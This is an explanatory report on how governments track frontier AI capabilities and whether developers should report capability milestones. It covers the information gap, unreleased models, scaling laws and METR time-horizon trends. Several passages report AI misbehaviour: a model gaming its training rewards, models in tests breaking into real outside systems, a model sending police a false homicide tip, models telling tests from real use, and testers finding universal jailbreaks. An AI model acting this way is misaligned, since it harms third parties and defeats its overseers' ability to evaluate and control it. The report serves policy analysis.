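# Government tracking of frontier AI capabilities and mandatory milestone reporting by developers

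## What capability tracking and milestone reporting mean

Capability tracking is a government's continuous measurement of what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, at home and abroad. Mandatory milestone reporting legally requires the companies that build such systems to notify the government when one of them reaches a level of ability set in advance. Supporters of both policies point out that developers see a new system before anyone else does, and that some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, matter to a state as soon as they exist. Doubters ask whether officials could choose the right level and whether a notice would reach them early enough to be useful.

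### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a model general-purpose if it performs a variety of tasks, such as writing text and operating a computer, unlike a chess program. Developers make these models by training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its outputs. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

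The figure of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) recurs in the debate. At 10^15 operations a second, a round number for a modern AI chip, a single chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform that many. A cluster of 100,000 such chips running at full speed would finish in just under twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of full speed. At 40 percent, the job would take about a month with 100,000 chips and nearly ten months with 10,000. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives these cluster sizes for training a frontier model and adds that the finished model can run on only a few chips. Bengio and colleagues judged that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

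A capability is what a model can do when competent people prompt it and give it tools, whether or not its developer allows that use. A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it. An evaluation is a structured test of a capability, and a benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a common score, which lets people compare systems. ImageNet, a collection of photographs for computers to label, was for years the standard benchmark in computer vision. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Passing a test on a simulated network is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a model could steal from a real company.

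*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Customers, journalists and outside researchers cannot examine a system that is used only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal obligations also apply only when a developer releases a system externally.

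### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Whittlestone and Clark, a Cambridge researcher and a member of the AI company Anthropic, set out an early and detailed plan for tracking AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They observed that governments use inflation figures to run the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had no comparable statistics for AI. Officials with questions about AI convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and too ad hoc.

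They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity for measurement and monitoring. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly so that changes show up. They used face recognition as an example. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades audited commercial vision systems from five companies and found that performance varied with a person's gender and skin type. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were audits at a single point in time, whereas monitoring would require a government to keep running such tests on deployed systems.

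The equivalent for hacking would be to put every new model through the same simulated break-in and plot the results. Whittlestone and Clark also suggest comparing trends. If AI for attack were developing much faster than AI for defense, a government might act to correct the balance.

The plan asked very little of developers. According to a footnote, governments would analyze commercially available systems and would not seek more access than an ordinary customer has. The paper allows for confidential exchanges between industry and government about emerging security threats, but it proposes no duty to report. The plan relied mostly on public information, such as papers, benchmark scores, compute estimates and products on the market. It assumed that important technologies spend years in visible research before they affect society, which was a fair description of face recognition and synthetic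 video. That assumption fits less well when a capability first appears in a model no outsider has seen, which is the case milestone reporting is meant to cover.

Whittlestone and Clark also expected that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy systems that harm third parties, and governments would have no tools to respond. They expected the information gap between developers and governments to widen until some deployment surprised policymakers and led to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Private funders would then pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

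These predictions carry no dates or numbers, so scoring them is partly a matter of taste. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, cite the early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which failed to address general-purpose models at all, as a case of regulators caught off guard. That illustrates the problem well. It is a poor test of the forecast, because the first draft was already public when Whittlestone and Clark wrote. And governments did not do nothing. Three public bodies now do part of the work:

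- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluates advanced models for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

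ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American body's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and adds that by November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Whittlestone and Clark had identified a likely way for their plan to fail, in which the measurement body never quite connects to the parts of government that make decisions. Something similar may have happened in Washington. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says a White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for a plan to move the center's leadership closer to the president's staff. Some critics fear that the new arrangement will let politics influence the center's findings.

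### One hacking model, five instruments

An imaginary case helps distinguish milestone reports from other ways of overseeing AI. On March 1 a developer finishes training a model and lets its own engineers use it. On March 20 the model passes a test that every earlier model failed, breaking into a copy of a company's network and taking a protected file without human help. On July 1 the developer lends the model to government testers. On September 1 it puts the model on sale. On November 15 criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

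A capability milestone is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that the rules treat as significant when reached. If passing this test is a milestone, the March 20 result is the trigger, which is the condition that starts the duty to report. The other instruments have different triggers or none.

| Instrument | What sets it off | What officials learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone report | A result at or above the preset level | The model can break into a network unaided | Days after March 20 |
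| Incident report | Harm, loss of control, theft of a model or, in some schemes, a near miss | Criminals used the model against a hospital | After November 15 |
| Published safety framework | The developer's decision to publish its plans | The developer tests for hacking and has a planned response to a pass | Possibly before March 1, but without the result |
| Pre-release testing | Access to the model, by agreement or by law | The testers' own measurement of the skill | July or August |
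| Licensing | An application to train or to release a model | Whatever the license conditions demand | Before training begins, or before September 1 |

The incident report comes last because it requires something to have gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection set up by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues described it, all about tangible harms from deployed systems. It did not track near misses or anticipated risks, so the model in the example would have no entry before November. Their own reporting scheme lists evidence of dangerous capabilities, including hacking, separately from harms and near misses, but one event can be both a milestone and an incident. If the model had escaped from the simulated network into a real one on March 20, the developer would have had both to report. Incidents can also happen before government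 testing is in place. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan stating which capabilities it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) names three early ones: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. A framework already does much of what a milestone rule would do, since it names a capability in advance and ties a response to it. But the developer picks the threshold, and officials can't learn from the plan alone whether or when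 a particular model crossed it.

Pre-release testing yields stronger evidence than a company's own account because officials or their contractors run the tests. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, so the American government learns about some models before the public does. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the full capability. The announcement does not include how long the developers had been using those models themselves, an interval of more than three months in the example. Outsiders also cannot check what the newer White House framework requires, because the administration had not published it by September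 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A test tied to release would also miss any model that never goes on sale. In 2025, Stix and colleagues forecast that developers would keep a growing number of their most capable systems for internal use, possibly for those systems' whole working lives, because automating AI research and keeping competitors uninformed are commercially valuable. If they are right, more models will have only the March date in the example, without the July and September dates.

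Licensing lets the government refuse permission, which reporting does not. Under a pure reporting duty, the developer sends its notice and carries on, and officials may decide to do nothing. Reporting is therefore a much lighter burden on developers but also a weaker protection. The two can overlap. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules that would include incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". If a model that fails its evaluation cannot be released, such a gate is in effect a licensing requirement.

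Reporting can also be a step before a mandatory pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led project, recommends setting the capability level that triggers a report well below the level that would force a pause. The same reasoning applies to private developers. If they only have to report capabilities that are already unacceptable, there is no time to prepare.

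Existing American rules rely on policies related to capability tracking and milestone reporting. The laws of California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a policy closer to milestone reporting, under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

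### The argument in six premises

The case for the two policies runs as follows.

1. An information gap exists. Developers know things about frontier models that governments need to know and do not.
2. Progress can outrun expectations. New abilities sometimes arrive sooner, or in larger steps, than a well-informed official would have guessed.
3. Late knowledge is costly, both for security and for the way power and economic gains are shared out.
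4. A state can observe progress abroad, where its own reporting laws do not reach.
5. Regulators can define a milestone precisely enough for a developer to know when a model has reached it.
6. Reports can arrive in time to matter, and officials can check them.

The harm from late knowledge depends on warning time, the period between when a government learns of a capability and when people who could misuse it gain access. In the example, a government that receives a prompt milestone report has 165 days of warning before the model goes on sale, while one that learns from testing that starts on July 1 has 62. If thieves copied the model in April, the government would have less warning in the first case and none in the second. Some of the damage may also be permanent. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, other states may have no feasible way to verify that its owner has deleted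 every copy.

Neither policy needs all six premises. A government could track AI without any agreed milestone by testing what is on sale and studying what is public. A domestic reporting duty could work even if foreign laboratories were opaque, though officials would then see only their own country's progress. Both policies would have little purpose if the information gap were trivial. If progress were smooth and easy to forecast, officials could estimate the date of the hacking pass from a trend line, and a yearly survey might serve them nearly as well as a notice within days.

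## What developers know that governments do not

The size of the information gap depends on the kind of information, and public sources fill some parts of it far better than others. Officials may not know that an unreleased model exists. They may know about a released model but not how it scored on the developer's own tests. They may also not know how much of its research a company has already automated with AI.

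### Unreleased models

There is little public evidence on how long developers hold models before releasing them, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, but they found a few cases with known dates. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

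The delay was shorter in a 2026 case. Anthropic was still training its Claude Mythos Preview model in February, when it discarded three days of training because the model had begun to game its rewards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It published the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and test results, on April 7. The public description therefore came at most about nine weeks after the model was finished, although staff were already using the model widely in the later stages of development.

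These cases are too few to establish a trend, and they don't all measure the same interval. A long wait is also not necessarily suspicious. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for using the early version of Voice Engine for safety research.

The capability gap between a developer's unreleased models and public ones matters more than the length of the delay before release. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That lag equaled 8 points on the index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, a model withheld for four months would be about that far ahead of anything outsiders can test. If progress speeds up, a four-month delay will create a larger gap.

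Developers do not release every model. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" and that it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for the later Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a newsletter commentary on Anthropic's disclosure. Anyone comparing only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 would have concluded that progress on this skill had stalled.

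Model 2 is not clear evidence of hoarding. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and thezvi points out that Model 2 could be highly specialized for internal tasks. But outsiders know about the model only because Anthropic chose to tell them, and its August 14 disclosure covered events only up to July 15.

### Test results on released models

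Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models. Some argued that the promise did not require same-day publication. But until Google published something about the tests, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model at all.

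Published test results can also leave a model's level of risk unclear. Transformer notes that one independent analyst could not tell from OpenAI's biological-weapons tests of its o1-preview model whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and was not sure OpenAI could tell either.

Anthropic's practice in 2026 was more open. Its June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, includes a public list of corrections, one of which changes the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low". The company still redacted parts of its April risk update on Mythos Preview, but it showed the full text to technical staff and promised it to some outside reviewers.

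When a developer publishes little, outsiders can buy access and run their own tests, but they test the commercial product with its safeguards switched on. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions that never refuse a request, and Stix and colleagues point out that the public cannot use these. Outside tests therefore tend to understate the skills that worry governments most.

### AI in the developer's own research

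On June 2, 2026, OpenAI wrote that policymakers "currently have limited visibility" into progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure this progress, and that tests triggered by a release may not be enough to track it. OpenAI has a stake in the policy debate, since it asks Congress in the same document to override state laws on frontier safety. Still, a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate how little officials can see of its work, and OpenAI proposed closer federal scrutiny as the remedy.

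The public gets this information in fragments. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. Yet *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview.

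Both figures can be right. Suppose AI makes half of a research project four times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, so it runs 1.6 times as fast. An outsider would need to know how the work divides before drawing any conclusion about the overall pace, and only the company has that information.

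Charnock and colleagues list the facts that would help, including the share of a company's internal AI use that goes to its internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders can see little evidence of any of these. Developers also have real reasons to withhold them. The numbers could reveal research strategy, and news that one company had shifted computing power toward internal work might push its rivals to do the same.

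This gap is partly a measurement problem. If nobody can reliably measure self-improvement, developers cannot simply report it to governments. They do have relevant evidence, such as usage logs, staff surveys and daily experience of working with the models.

### Incidents that took months to surface

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are the best-dated record of how long it can take for people outside a company to learn about an incident. In each case below, a Claude model under test did something on the real internet that nobody had intended.

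| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | By September | September |
| Three other models broke into the systems of three organizations | April onward | July 27 | July 30 |
| Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved homicide | July 18 | October 7 | October 9 |

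Most of the delay in the first two rows came before Anthropic knew about the break-ins. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its records on July 23 and found the three break-ins on July 24, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published on July 30. The earliest break-in went undiscovered for roughly three months or more, and Anthropic published six days after finding it.

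The January case took longer because the July search missed it. Anthropic had used AI agents to look through about 141,000 test records, and the agents overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

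Anthropic took 81 days to report the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department had not known about the tip until then and confirmed that its system had marked the message as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies.

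This record is mixed evidence for the first premise. It confirms that the people affected could not be relied on to raise the alarm, since neither of the two break-in victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. But Anthropic itself held the evidence from April until late July without knowing what was in it. A law requiring developers to report within a set time of discovering an incident would have sped up reporting by a few days. For the break-ins to be reported months earlier, someone inside or outside the company would have had to read the logs sooner.

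The incidents are also weaker evidence of hidden capability than they seem. In the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July, the models gained access with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Outsiders mainly lacked knowledge of how the models behaved when a test went wrong.

### How much outsiders already learn

Governments arguably already know most of what they need. Epoch AI's index tracks the progress of released models without a regulator's help. System cards add the developers' own results, and the Mythos Preview card documented a large jump in capability, including in hacking, before Anthropic had made the model generally available. A milestone report would have contained much the same information, and no law required Anthropic to send one.

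Independent testers see more, sometimes before a model is released. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's progress report (2025). Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used AI and how fast it was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the companies as a whole, so it could include models with no release date. This access is the strongest evidence that voluntary arrangements can cover unreleased models and internal research.

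Governments also learn about models through their own testing. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, as Charnock and colleagues describe. Government testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks" (single methods that defeat a safeguard across many requests), and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. By May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated agreements dating from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing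 after release.

So the American government knows more than the public does about developers' models, but how much more depends on what developers choose to share. Anthropic could show CAISI a model it never plans to release, such as Model 2, but an official who didn't know the model existed would not know to ask about it.

METR openly describes a similar weakness in its exercise. Any company could leave without public notice before it had approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Participants could also redact what they had shared. METR held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. These limits don't make the findings wrong, but they do mean that the arrangement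 works least well for a developer with something to hide.

### From public data to inside access

When Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information in 2021, governments could still get a fair picture of what was coming from public research. Whittlestone and Clark also cited early work on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the resources used to train a model and its performance, as a rough guide to systems nobody had built yet.

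Later authors ask for more because two things changed. Leading companies came to see secrecy as a competitive advantage, so published research became a poorer guide to their best work. Models also became able to have large effects before they went on sale. In 2021 a government could reasonably wait for a product's release, because most of the consequences began then. By 2026 unreleased models were writing company code, helping to build their successors and, in a few badly configured tests, breaking into real networks.

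Stix and colleagues want developers to tell selected government agencies about the capabilities and test results of internal systems before they start using those systems internally. Barnett asks for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of computing hardware, and warns that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Both proposals would give officials much more information than an ordinary customer could see.

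Public sources could close most of the gap in test results on released models, because developers can publish fuller system cards and anyone can check many of the results by testing the product. The exception is dangerous skills that safeguards conceal, which testers need special access to measure. Public sources cannot close the gap on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. They can do even less to show how much of a company's own research AI does, because a product reveals little about how its developer built it. For both unreleased models and AI's share of research, governments currently rely on what developers choose to tell them.

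## Whether AI capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps

Learning about a model four months late does a government little harm if AI improves slowly and evenly, but much more if it improves fast or in leaps. Supporters of milestone reports often call AI progress "nonlinear", while doubters point to charts that look very regular. Both can be right, because people use "nonlinear" to describe four different patterns.

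### Four patterns that people call nonlinear

- Steady exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every seven months, it goes from one hour to two in the first seven months and from eight hours to sixteen in the fourth.
- Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, so that the doubling time shrinks from, say, seven months to four.
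- A jump in the ability itself is a single step far larger than the trend predicts, and it shows up on any sensible measure of that ability.
- A smooth rise can cross a practical threshold. A model that needs slightly less expert help with each version is of little use to an unskilled criminal until it needs none.

Officials can extrapolate steady exponential growth from a few good measurements. They will notice acceleration only if they measure often enough to see the doubling time change. Earlier trends don't predict a true jump, so only people who have tested the new model know about it. Officials can forecast when a quantity will cross a threshold only if they know where the threshold is and are measuring that quantity.

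### Scaling laws

The case for smoothness starts with scaling laws, which tie a model's error to its training resources. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, called a token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it always gives the right token a one-in-four chance, its loss is 1.39. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss L falls as a power of training compute C when developers choose the model's size well:

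L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 0.89, an 11 percent cut. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues refined the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to several hundred training runs.

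A model's loss, or prediction error, falls predictably with more compute if the training recipe stays fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own model, with 70 billion weights, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used about the same compute. A better recipe can therefore lower the loss at every level of compute at once. The loss also doesn't show whether a model has the specific skills governments care about, such as hacking.

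### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper plots scores on tasks such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering exam questions against training compute for several families of models. Many of the curves stay flat near zero or chance and then rise sharply. On simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved steeply. Google's LaMDA models began to improve steeply at about 10^23 FLOP. If abilities do emerge this way, a developer could train a larger model and find a dangerous skill that earlier tests gave no sign of.

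*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sharp jumps in measured capability usually come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a break-in takes ten independent steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.80 completes the break-in 11 percent of the time, since 0.80^10 = 0.107. At 0.90 per step the figure is 35 percent, and at 0.99 it is 90 percent. Per-step accuracy can therefore rise gradually while the rate of completed break-ins stays near zero and then rises sharply.

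Small tests hide some of the improvement that occurs while success rates are still near zero. With a 0.60 chance of success at each step, the model completes the job 0.6 percent of the time, so a test of 100 attempts would more likely than not record no successes.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation in three ways. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, and the curve became smooth. They found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large public collection of tasks appeared under just two harsh metrics, one of which required an exact match with the right answer. They also made ordinary image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh metric.

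Later work has partly explained emergence. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent skills followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. In the same year, Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models scored at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues explained that scores on multiple-choice tests remain hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the listed wrong answers, which changes less regularly than the probability of the right one.

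Apparent jumps in AI capabilities are largely a result of all-or-nothing scoring, but this is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. An attack on a hospital's computers that gets nine steps out of ten right still fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the hospital. Governments that record how far a model gets through a break-in will see a success coming. If they record only whether the model completed it, the first success will look sudden.

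### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced the most widely cited measure of AI progress, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits a curve for the probability P that the model completes a task of length t:

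P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), a formula that METR (2026) published along with a correction to its earlier fitting method. If h is 12 hours, the 80 percent horizon is three hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5. A headline horizon can therefore be many times longer than the tasks anyone could safely delegate to the model.

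METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. A model's chance of success also varies across tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

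The original paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January and got about the same long-run figure, 196 days. Estimated doubling times for recent years are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated from METR's enlarged task set that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

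| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Recent models, as of early 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times |

The time horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom. At one doubling every four months, the frontier would need more than 14 months to grow by that much.

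With Opus 4.6, it is also hard to tell a jump from noise. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 over that period, but the estimate grew by a factor of about 2.4. That could be a jump, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to 5.3 hours, so there may also have been almost no progress.

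The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. It had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its task set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

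Outside analysts have since tested how much the results depend on METR's choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

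Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raised a different problem by checking how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models moved through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years took relatively little improvement. This can't explain the fast growth of 2025 and 2026, when the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

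### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index allows comparisons of AI models over long periods, which are difficult with individual benchmarks. Once most models score above 95 percent on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and a harder replacement has no scores for the older models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α, and they assumed that the expected score is

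score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The formula also shows that a raw benchmark score misleads, because equal gains in capability look like a surge in the middle of the scale and a slowdown near the top. On a test with a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 110 points scores 12 percent, one at 130 scores 50 percent, one at 150 scores 88 percent, and one at 170 scores 98 percent.

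Ho and colleagues did not assume that capabilities grow in any particular way over time, so their method can be used to look for changes of pace. They found that it could detect a sudden acceleration in simulated data. They also estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI analyzed the real index, also in December 2025, and found that the best models had gained about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Epoch noted that the pace changed at about the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has a model practice tasks and reinforces whatever succeeds.

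There is newer evidence of a second acceleration, though outsiders can check less of it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data during part of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays its main finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

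Mowshowitz points out that if the chart includes only public models, a reader could argue that Anthropic made one large step with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. With the unreleased models added, the chart shows acceleration. This matters for tracking because an outsider and an insider could honestly disagree about which had happened, and they would make different forecasts for the following year.

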